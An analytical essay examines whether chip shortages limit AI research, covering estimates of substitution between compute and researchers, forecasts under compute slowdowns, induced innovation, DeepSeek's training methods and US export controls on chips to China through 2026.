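
where w is the wage and r the price of compute. The result was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make chips and researchers good substitutes.

They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Experiments may have to grow with frontier models, because a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

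In the worked example, a laboratory would keep 46% of its research output under the first estimate and 10% under the second. Which estimate is closer depends on whether small experiments predict results at the frontier, and the evidence on scale-dependent gains is mixed. Tian and colleagues used much smaller runs to correctly predict a large gain, but the advantage of several new optimisers shrank as models grew.

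The question can't be settled from the spending data, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's figures imply that research spending was about nine times training spending. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the ratio had been steady. But assuming a steady ratio also means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Using a fixed ratio also makes the second regression partly circular, because research compute is calculated as a third of training compute and then explained partly by training compute. This partly explains the fit of 98%.

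The estimate of 2.58 isn't robust either. It drops to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. A value of 0.89 would mean that chips and researchers are mild complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar.

### The case against a bottleneck

Most of the argument about σ concerns a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute could stop this early, citing, as an example, an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing. With equal weights, that figure implies even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold.

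Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that estimates from factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. They also tend to be higher over longer periods, as firms reorganise to use whichever input is abundant. A laboratory that makes its algorithms twice as efficient can also run twice as many experiments on the same chips, if it holds the capability of the test models constant.

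Sceptics can object that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these always need nearly as much compute as a frontier training run. Forethought responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but it is based on the whole world's chips. The leading laboratories have taken a growing share of those chips, so each may be able to run about as many large experiments as before. They have also hired many more researchers, which could have hidden a slowdown if σ is above zero.

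Forethought itself guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise by a factor of 100,000 within a year on fixed hardware, and calls these numbers very tentative.

This dispute matters less for hardware limits than for the case Forethought considers, where compute stays fixed and research labour multiplies. A hardware limit reduces compute while the staff stays the same size, and then the difference between 0.7 and 1 is small. The laboratory in the example keeps 28 to 32% of its research output across Forethought's preferred range, compared with 24% at the manufacturing figure. Someone who accepts Forethought's whole reply could still expect a tenfold cut in chips to reduce research output by more than two thirds, as long as chips and people have equal weight.

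### Slower growth in compute

A limit on chip production would slow the growth of everyone's compute, rather than remove a laboratory's chips all at once as in the scenario so far. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (November 2025), estimates how such a slowdown would affect a model's time horizon. This measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

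In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and efficiency A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is research compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Because of this growing difficulty, A can keep growing at a steady rate only if E keeps growing too. If research compute and training compute rise together, the growth rate of the time horizon ends up proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the time horizon's.

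The model's key assumption is that research compute is the only input that limits discovery. Neither people nor AI systems can replace it, so the model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker added researchers to the model, using an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight, the result changed little. Halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, because slower growth in training compute directly causes much of the slowdown.

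A one-time loss of compute slows progress at first, but the growth rate eventually recovers if compute resumes its growth, because easier ideas remain to be found. Under the OpenAI estimates, a laboratory that permanently had a tenth of the research compute would reach about half the efficiency it otherwise would have, assuming it learned nothing from others.

For their forecast they used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028:

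| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | About 7 years |

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown. As a check, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that ten times the training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

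Measurements from 2026 don't yet test the forecast, since compute hasn't slowed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But the measurements are some evidence against strict proportionality. Tadepalli cites METR's revised figures, published in 2026, in which time horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023. Growth has been about 50% faster since 2023, but estimates of frontier training compute show no matching acceleration. Spending on experiments may have accelerated instead, or reinforcement learning may have boosted progress in a way that compute growth doesn't explain.

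The slowdown is still likely once the leading laboratories can grow only as fast as chip production. Chip production would be hard to speed up because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

### Whether laboratories are short of chips or of people

The weight γ matters about as much as the elasticity. In theory, one can infer it from a company's accounts, because a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes at the margin. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. The OpenAI estimate above puts labour's share at two thirds. If σ is 1, a tenfold cut in compute leaves 22% of research output under the first estimate and 47% under the second.

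Company accounts are not detailed enough to narrow this down. According to press reports that Epoch AI compiled, Anthropic expected total expenses of about $9.7 billion for 2025 and spent $4.1 billion on training models. Epoch AI couldn't separate out its staff costs. Accounts also show what a company chose to spend at market prices, whereas a developer that has money but can't buy chips because of export controls values more chips at far above their list price.

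Growth rates suggest that laboratories want more staff and more compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold. For better evidence, they propose that companies ask research managers to estimate how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. They suggest that a laboratory could learn still more by assigning chips and staff to its teams at random, though that would be expensive. They describe the findings so far on how well chips and labour replace each other as inconclusive.

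Forethought cites interviews with eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its average one. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they suggest that a developer short of chips could make up a good deal of the lost progress by hiring better researchers, if it can find them.

Companies that copy proven methods still need compute for research. Two smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spend only a minority of their R&D compute budgets on final training runs, even though a developer that copies can skip the failed experiments and should in principle spend most of its compute on final runs. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three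 months for a new training run, and often it first has to work out which details matter.

### When chips do the research

People have done nearly all the research discussed so far, and a hardware limit doesn't take people away. AI agents, programs that write code and run experiments with little supervision, need chips to work at all. Whitfill and Wu put this into their model by writing research labour as

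L = H + A × K_inf / c,

where H is human labour, K_inf the compute available for running agents, and c the compute one agent needs, before improvements in efficiency. A developer that loses nine tenths of its chips then loses nine tenths of its agents along with its experiments. With equal weights as before, its remaining research output depends on how much of the labour the agents were doing:

| Elasticity σ | People do all the work | Agents do half | Agents do all |
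|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 29% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Once AI agents do all the research, a hardware limit would reduce both the labor and the computing power available for experiments, so it would no longer matter how easily one can replace the other. A hardware limit would therefore reduce research more as research becomes automated, and a developer with good scientists and few chips would lose much of its present advantage. It could offset some of this loss by moving chips from serving customers to research, or by building agents that need less computing power.

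Tadepalli treats cheaper agents as equivalent to growth in the number of researchers. In this model, AI progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if agents can take over a growing share of research tasks and the compute needed to run them also falls fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and the compute condition was the weaker of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't a forecast. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so it probably overstates the prospects of a developer with limited chips.

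The laboratories report that agents already do a good deal, though these figures are their own:

- OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic staff estimated, in a survey published in April 2026, that using Claude made them about four times as productive.

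OpenAI's figure is the most relevant to a chip shortage, because chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time. But it is hard to interpret without the starting share, since a hundredfold rise from 0.1% would reach only 10%. Lines of code are a weak measure of research. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers gave an estimate of 1.4- to 2-fold, but this is also self-reported.

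Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate to test whether AI research could already keep accelerating on fixed hardware. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their condition is

(return to research) × (productivity gain per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. It is set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is the number of index points gained when effective compute rises 2.7-fold. The condition therefore holds if one more index point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, and with METR's survey figures it would be only 2 to 4%.

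Under those numbers, agents alone can't sustain an acceleration, and a freeze on hardware would eventually slow research. But the threshold is sensitive to how fast efficiency is assumed to grow. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and research inputs still triple, the required gain falls from 15% to about 9%, which matches the figure from Anthropic's survey. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

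An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents can soon run out of useful things to do. The agents looked for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human volunteers compete to train faster. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. Human contributors kept finding more, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task. If they are typical, a laboratory short of chips would lose little by running fewer agents, and the shortage would mainly limit its experiments.

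## Whether scarcity makes developers more inventive

A developer that loses chips can run fewer experiments, but it also has more reason to look for ways to use less compute. Training methods are improving everywhere, so rising efficiency at a restricted developer doesn't show that the shortage helped. The critics are right only if the shortage led to gains that nobody would have made, or would have made only later, if chips had been plentiful.

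### When a shortage encourages invention

Economists call invention prompted by scarcity "induced innovation". The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that a change in relative prices spurs invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Historians have used the idea to explain why American manufacturers, who had to pay high wages, mechanised faster than British ones in the 19th century. The spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where wages were lower and the machine saved less money.

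In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2010) collects these examples and explains why the reasoning can fail. When workers are scarce, fewer are available to use a new machine, and firms that pay high wages stand to profit less from it. In the most common models of economic growth, these effects dominate and scarcity slows innovation.

Which effect is stronger depends on whether better technology makes an extra worker more or less valuable. If a machine takes over tasks that people used to do, improving it makes an extra worker less valuable, so a labour shortage encourages improvement. But a shortage discourages improvement if the technology makes each worker more productive, because fewer workers would benefit. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a better algorithm makes an extra chip more or less valuable.

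Even where scarcity encourages invention, the gain can be small compared with the loss. In a numerical example from Acemoglu, a minimum wage cuts employment by almost half, from 1/64 to 1/125, while the measure of technology rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Total output can fall or rise, depending on how heavily production relies on the goods that embody the new technology.

He also shows that in a perfectly competitive economy without spillovers, a small change in technology caused by a shortage of workers can't raise net output at the original supply of workers, because firms had already chosen the best technology for that supply. The change can raise it only if firms had been investing too little in technology, for instance because rivals get much of the benefit. This may well be true of AI, where published methods help everybody.

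### The reward for one per cent more efficiency

Effective compute, x, is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by physical compute, A × C. Let V(x) be what that effective compute is worth to the developer. Raising A by 1% also raises x by 1%, so the reward for the improvement is about

0.01 × x × V′(x),

where V′ is the value of one more unit of effective compute. A chip shortage lowers x. Whether it raises or lowers the reward depends on how quickly V flattens:

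| Value V(x) | Reward for 1% more efficiency is proportional to | Reward after losing nine tenths of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| √x | √x | Falls by 68% |
| ln x | 1 (a constant) | Unchanged |
| −x^(−0.05) | x^(−0.05) | Rises by 12% |
| −1/x | 1/x | Ten times as large |

If the value of effective compute, V, grows logarithmically, every doubling is worth the same, and a developer with 1,000 chips gains as much from a 1% efficiency improvement as one with 10,000. The developer with more chips has the stronger incentive to improve efficiency if V rises faster than a logarithm, and the developer with fewer chips does if V flattens sooner.

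The third row uses the slope that Kaplan and colleagues measured for training loss. A developer that cared only about loss would therefore have only a 12% stronger incentive to improve efficiency after a tenfold cut in compute. Commercial value could follow a very different curve. If most customers choose the best model, being slightly ahead may be worth a great deal, while a developer far behind gains little from a small improvement. A government that needs a model good enough for one particular job gains little from exceeding that standard, but may work very hard to reach it with few chips.

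Acemoglu applies the same test to a firm that combines its scarce input with others. With constant returns to scale, his condition implies that scarcity encourages methods for getting more out of an input only if other inputs are poor substitutes for it and its share of costs is small. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, the share has to be below 30%. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests that compute's share is well above 30%. With those numbers, a chip shortage would weaken the incentive to use compute more efficiently, unless the value of better models levels off enough to reverse the result.

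A larger reward also has to make up for the research becoming harder to do. In the earlier example, a laboratory that lost nine tenths of its research compute needed ten times as many researchers to restore its output, even at an elasticity of 1. A 12% stronger incentive seems unlikely to produce that large an increase in researchers.

### Why laboratories with plenty of chips also economise

Developers with plenty of compute also have a reason to save it, because the same percentage saving is worth more to a company with a larger computing bill. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, so making all of that work 1% more efficient would have been worth about $90 million. The company could use the freed chips for more experiments, a larger model or more customers.

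Greater efficiency can increase total use of a resource, an effect economists associate with William Stanley Jevons. He observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power made it worthwhile to use engines for more things. In AI, a method that halves the compute needed for a given model may lead the developer to train a model twice as large.

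The same algebra shows when this happens. A developer that can buy any number of chips at price p stops buying when the last one is worth just what it costs, which means A × V′(x) = p. Multiplying both sides by C gives

p × C = x × V′(x).

The left side is total spending on chips, and the right side is the quantity that determined the reward for efficiency in the table. If this quantity grows with x, better methods lead the developer to spend more on chips, as Jevons would expect, but losing chips also weakens the incentive to improve methods. If it shrinks with x, better methods reduce spending, and a shortage strengthens the incentive.

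People sometimes argue both that efficient models will increase the demand for chips and that taking chips away will make developers more inventive. These claims conflict for a single developer with a single V. Both could hold if V rises steeply for leading American laboratories and flattens early for restricted Chinese ones, but anyone who makes both arguments needs to show that the laboratories differ in this way.

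Spending on frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year while methods have also improved. This is consistent with better methods increasing spending, though investors' expectations and competition between laboratories could also explain the growth. The pattern still gives some reason to doubt that leading developers would work harder on efficiency if a limit cut their supply of hardware.

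### Energy prices and the cotton famine

Researchers have measured how invention responded to two historical shortages. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (1999), Popp counted American patents in 22 energy technologies from 1970 to 1994. Half of the technologies concerned energy supply, such as solar power, and half concerned energy use, such as recovering waste heat from factories. He measured each technology's patents as a share of all patents, so that a general rise in patenting wouldn't look like a response to energy prices.

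During the energy crises of the 1970s, patent applications jumped in most of the technologies Popp studied. They responded quickly, following current prices more closely than past prices. But patenting in most fields peaked in the late 1970s, even though prices kept rising until 1981. Popp suspected diminishing returns, meaning inventors had used up the easier ideas. In the published version, Popp (2002) finds that both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge had strongly significant effects on innovation.

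*The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001) attributes only one third of the change in energy use after a price change to induced innovation, and two thirds to ordinary substitution, such as using more of another input. If developers respond to expensive chips in a similar way, smaller models and fewer experiments would save more compute than new algorithms.

Britain's cotton shortage in the 1860s is closer to an export control, because supply fell suddenly and for reasons outside the industry. In 1860 the United States supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton. When the Civil War and the Union blockade cut off this supply, British textile output fell by as much as half and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost work. India was the main alternative, but its cotton was dirtier and harder to prepare for spinning.

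Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, tracked patents for three kinds of machines that dealt with these problems: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and carding machines that remove dirt. Before the war, they made up 4 to 6% of the patents he studied in cotton preparation and spinning. Their share rose above 15% during the war and fell back to 6% by 1867. He compared them with 19 other groups of spinning technology and estimated an increase of about 3.5-fold (1.25 on a logarithmic scale).

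The machines seem to have worked. Hanlon calculates that the waste from spinning Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30% between 1862 and 1868. One manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, went through four gin designs in four years.

This is good evidence that a shortage can cause invention. It is weaker evidence that a shortage leads people to use less of the scarce input, because the inventors Hanlon studied were mostly making Indian cotton usable in place of American cotton. He notes that theory predicts this kind of invention when the two inputs substitute easily for each other. With chips, developers would similarly work on getting good results from whatever chips they can still buy, which may or may not yield methods that need fewer operations. The mills also lost a great deal of production despite a rush of new machinery.

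### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

Most arguments about scarcity and invention in AI use DeepSeek as their example. The company released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 after training it on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the US export controls of October 2022. The H800 does the arithmetic for AI training as fast as the H100, but exchanges data with other chips in the same server at less than half the speed.

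DeepSeek reported training its model in 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Meta used about eleven times as many, 30.84 million on H100s, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues describe as performing comparably to DeepSeek's model or worse. They take this difference as a sign that better algorithms could keep raising capability even if compute stopped growing, but note that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

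Llama 3.1 405B and V3 both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, while V3 activated only 37 billion. Training Llama took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11.5 times the estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. Nearly all of V3's saving in operations therefore came from its sparse mixture-of-experts design.

Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek and 3.4 × 10¹⁴ for Meta. DeepSeek got about as much work out of each H800 as Meta got out of each unrestricted H100, but not more. Its engineers did well to match Meta with slower connections, although they were helped by 8-bit arithmetic, which can run up to twice as fast as the usual 16-bit kind.

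The often-quoted cost of V3, about $5.6 million, is the 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers the training run that produced the released model. DeepSeek's technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took 9.6 to 22.6% of R&D compute spending. If the same range applied to DeepSeek, the R&D compute behind V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million.

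DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model built from the V3 base model by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained it mainly on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program can check. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so it does not need a second large model to judge how promising each attempt is, which saves memory and computation. DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra training at $294,000, not counting V3. OpenAI had released a preview of its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so other developers already knew that the general approach worked.

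### Which techniques answered the chips' limits

Some of DeepSeek's techniques dealt with slow connections, while others would have been useful on any chip:

| Technique | What it mainly saves | Earlier history | Link to the H800's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | Operations per token | Proposed in 1991; in large language models by 2017 | Weak; adds traffic between chips |
| Compressed attention memory (multi-head latent attention) | Memory when the model runs | DeepSeek's own, from 2024; others had worked on the same problem since 2019 | Weak |
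| 8-bit training | Time, memory and traffic | Nvidia announced chips with 8-bit support in March 2022 | Partial; less data to move |
| Communication scheduling and routing | Time spent waiting for data | A standard concern in large clusters; DeepSeek designed new versions | Strong |

The idea behind mixture of experts dates from 1991, three decades before the controls. Google researchers trained large models of this kind while they had plenty of chips. Sanderson and colleagues cite one, the Switch Transformer of 2022, which trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model with the same compute per token. DeepSeek refined the design before V3, and in 2024 reported that a model with 16 billion parameters could match Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute.

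Sparse experts are an unexpected choice for a developer limited mainly by slow connections, because the experts are usually spread over many chips and each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back. DeepSeek reduced this burden by sending each token to experts in at most four servers and by scheduling computation so that chips could keep working while data was in transit. It also reserved part of each chip for communication. During training, it avoided a common way of splitting individual layers across chips, because that works badly when the chips in a server exchange data slowly.

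The decision not to split layers is the clearest response to the export controls. Even the rest of the communication work may not have been a response to them, since much of it dealt with traffic between servers, which also slows clusters of H100s.

Multi-head latent attention compresses the information a model stores about earlier tokens, which makes long conversations cheaper to serve. Any company with many users would want that. DeepSeek might have worked on the method less urgently if it had had more chips, but the method itself is not evidence either way.

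### Adaptation or a point on the trend

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) describe DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as examples of China's capacity to innovate under constraint. In an interview published in 2024 and quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

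Liang's remark is better evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek than that they made it inventive, since he would have had less reason to complain if the shortage had helped. The shortage could have done both, by forcing his engineers to find savings while preventing them from using those savings in a larger model.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly what existing trends would predict. He estimated that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. He also wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained nine to twelve months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At that rate of decline, V3's $5.6 million training cost would have been $16 million to $22 million when Sonnet was trained. This is close to the low end of "a few tens of millions", and Amodei considered V3 the weaker model. His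 figure for Sonnet deserves some caution because he was arguing for tighter export controls, his company competes with DeepSeek, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure.

The result depends largely on which model V3 is compared with. Llama 3.1 405B is a poor guide to what the best methods could do at the time, because Meta deliberately chose an ordinary dense design, partly because it is more stable to train. Compared with that model, V3's 11.5-fold saving looks far ahead of the trend, since at threefold yearly progress, methods should have improved only 1.6-fold in the five months between the two releases.

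Comparing V3 with GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier, gives a different result. GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 should have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 used roughly twice that and was considerably better. That looks consistent with the trend, although GPT-4's compute is too uncertain for the comparison to show much.

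The shortage may have made DeepSeek adopt sparse experts sooner and more aggressively. That would support the adaptation reading, because adoption matters as much as invention here and Acemoglu's theory covers both. But well-supplied developers, and others outside the controls, were already moving in the same direction. Google, which had ample chips, announced in early 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used a mixture of experts, and the French company Mistral had released such a model a few months earlier.

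Judging the effect of scarcity by DeepSeek also introduces selection bias, because many Chinese developers faced the same controls and DeepSeek became famous for doing unusually well. Its success could reflect good researchers and good management. To credit the shortage, one would have to show that restricted developers as a group improved faster than they would have without the controls.

The trend explains the size of DeepSeek's gain reasonably well. Scarcity plausibly prompted some of the engineering that kept the H800's slow connections from reducing performance further. This is consistent with the cotton famine, when British inventors worked to make the available material usable.

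### Evidence beyond DeepSeek

To look for a wider change in research, Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six topics related to scarce compute, including model compression, memory use, training efficiency and running models on small devices. They then measured how the difference between Chinese and American output on each topic changed after the third quarter of 2022, just before the controls. China's output on these topics rose relative to American output.

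The timing fits the argument, but the measure can't isolate a response to scarcity because it subtracts American counts from Chinese counts without dividing by each country's total AI research. Suppose China had 1,000 contributions on efficiency and the United States had 800, and AI research of every kind then doubled in both countries. The difference would grow from 200 to 400, although efficiency's share of research had not changed in either country.

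Other things changed at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and researchers everywhere became more interested in running language models cheaply. Leading American companies also publish less about their methods than they used to, which lowers the American count even if their researchers work on efficiency as much as before. Finally, most of the six topics concern running, shrinking or adapting models, and only one is specifically about compute for training.

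The same study examined how often developers copied software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, around four US policy events. Weekly copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project in the series associated with China and by 0.012 in the American one. Jin and colleagues assigned copies to countries by the time of day, counting those made up to hour 17 as Chinese. If these are GitHub's standard UTC times, that includes most of the European working day. One of the four events was the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chipmaking. Copying a project also shows interest in open software rather than the invention of a more efficient way to train models.

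Export controls can also affect chipmakers. Research that Jin and colleagues cite suggests that US restrictions encouraged China to replace foreign technology with its own. But controls affect chipmakers differently from AI laboratories. When controls keep foreign chips out of a market, a domestic chipmaker gains customers and a larger market for its inventions, while an AI laboratory loses something it needs for its research.

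### What a proper test would compare

A convincing study would need to estimate what restricted developers would have done with more chips. The simplest design would compare restricted and unrestricted developers with similar budgets, staff and earlier rates of improvement, before and after the controls began in October 2022. If scarcity causes extra efficiency, the restricted group's efficiency should start to improve faster relative to the others, and faster still after October 2023, when the United States also banned sales of the H800 to China.

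The outcome should be the compute-equivalent gain from each developer's methods. Researchers could measure it with retraining experiments like Patel and Han's, but they would need larger runs to capture gains that depend on scale. They would have to exclude distilled models, or count the compute used to train the model that supplied the outputs. They would also need to include compute used for research and failed projects, since a developer that uses ten times as much compute on experiments to halve the compute for its final run hasn't reduced its total use yet.

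Hanlon's approach suggests a more specific test. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed for training but had slower connections between chips. If Chinese developers were responding to that limit, they should have improved mainly at reducing communication between chips in the same server, and much less at reducing the number of operations. If they improved equally at both, a general cause such as better researchers or more funding would be more likely.

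University groups and small companies outside China could provide another comparison, since they have long had far fewer chips than the leading laboratories because of limited money rather than export controls. If scarcity by itself makes researchers more inventive, these groups should find more efficiency gains per researcher than well-supplied ones, including gains that still help at frontier scale.

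## What export controls have done to Chinese AI development

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, which makes China the largest real test of what AI developers do when they can't buy the hardware they want. The test is messy because the US government changed the rules almost every year, Chinese companies found other supplies, and the Chinese government blocked some chips that the US was willing to sell. But analysts have estimated both how far Chinese models trail American ones and how much compute China has, so we can check whether the compute shortage explains the lag.

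### Four years of changing rules

The rules of 7 October 2022 covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips critical for military advantage. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so fell outside the rules. BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion and adopted performance density, which relates a chip's computing performance to its size. BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries.

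Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it was better suited to running models for users than to training them. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024) reports that in December 2024 BIS added controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. In April 2025 BIS also required licences for the H20. It relented in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

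In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes it as a worldwide system that would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. The Trump administration announced later that year that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it was never enforced.

In January 2026, new American licensing reopened a path for sales to China of the H200, a far better training chip than the H20, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. But China in effect blocked the H200 to push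 its companies towards domestic chips, according to a December 2026 analysis in the Hindustan Times. Beijing therefore chose some of the scarcity in 2026, so the effects of that scarcity can't be attributed entirely to American controls.

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in another country. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore calls the new rule on remote access a significant policy shift. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under US arms embargoes, access to a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access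 to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", whether in one data centre or in several linked ones. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the remote-access rule covers cases where someone else uses the computing power to train a model for a Chinese company.

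Twelve million units is roughly 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about a year to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The threshold leaves room for experiments and fine-tuning but not for training a new flagship model on a normal schedule.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a gap of three months and about 7 points. Analysts often use the gap between open and closed models to measure China's lag because the strongest open models are now Chinese, but the two aren't the same, since Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI and Google have released open ones.

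The figure in months can also understate the gap. Eight points is the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. Single comparisons aren't reliable, since the roughly 90% uncertainty interval for K2.6's score spans about ten points, but these don't suggest that four months is too high.

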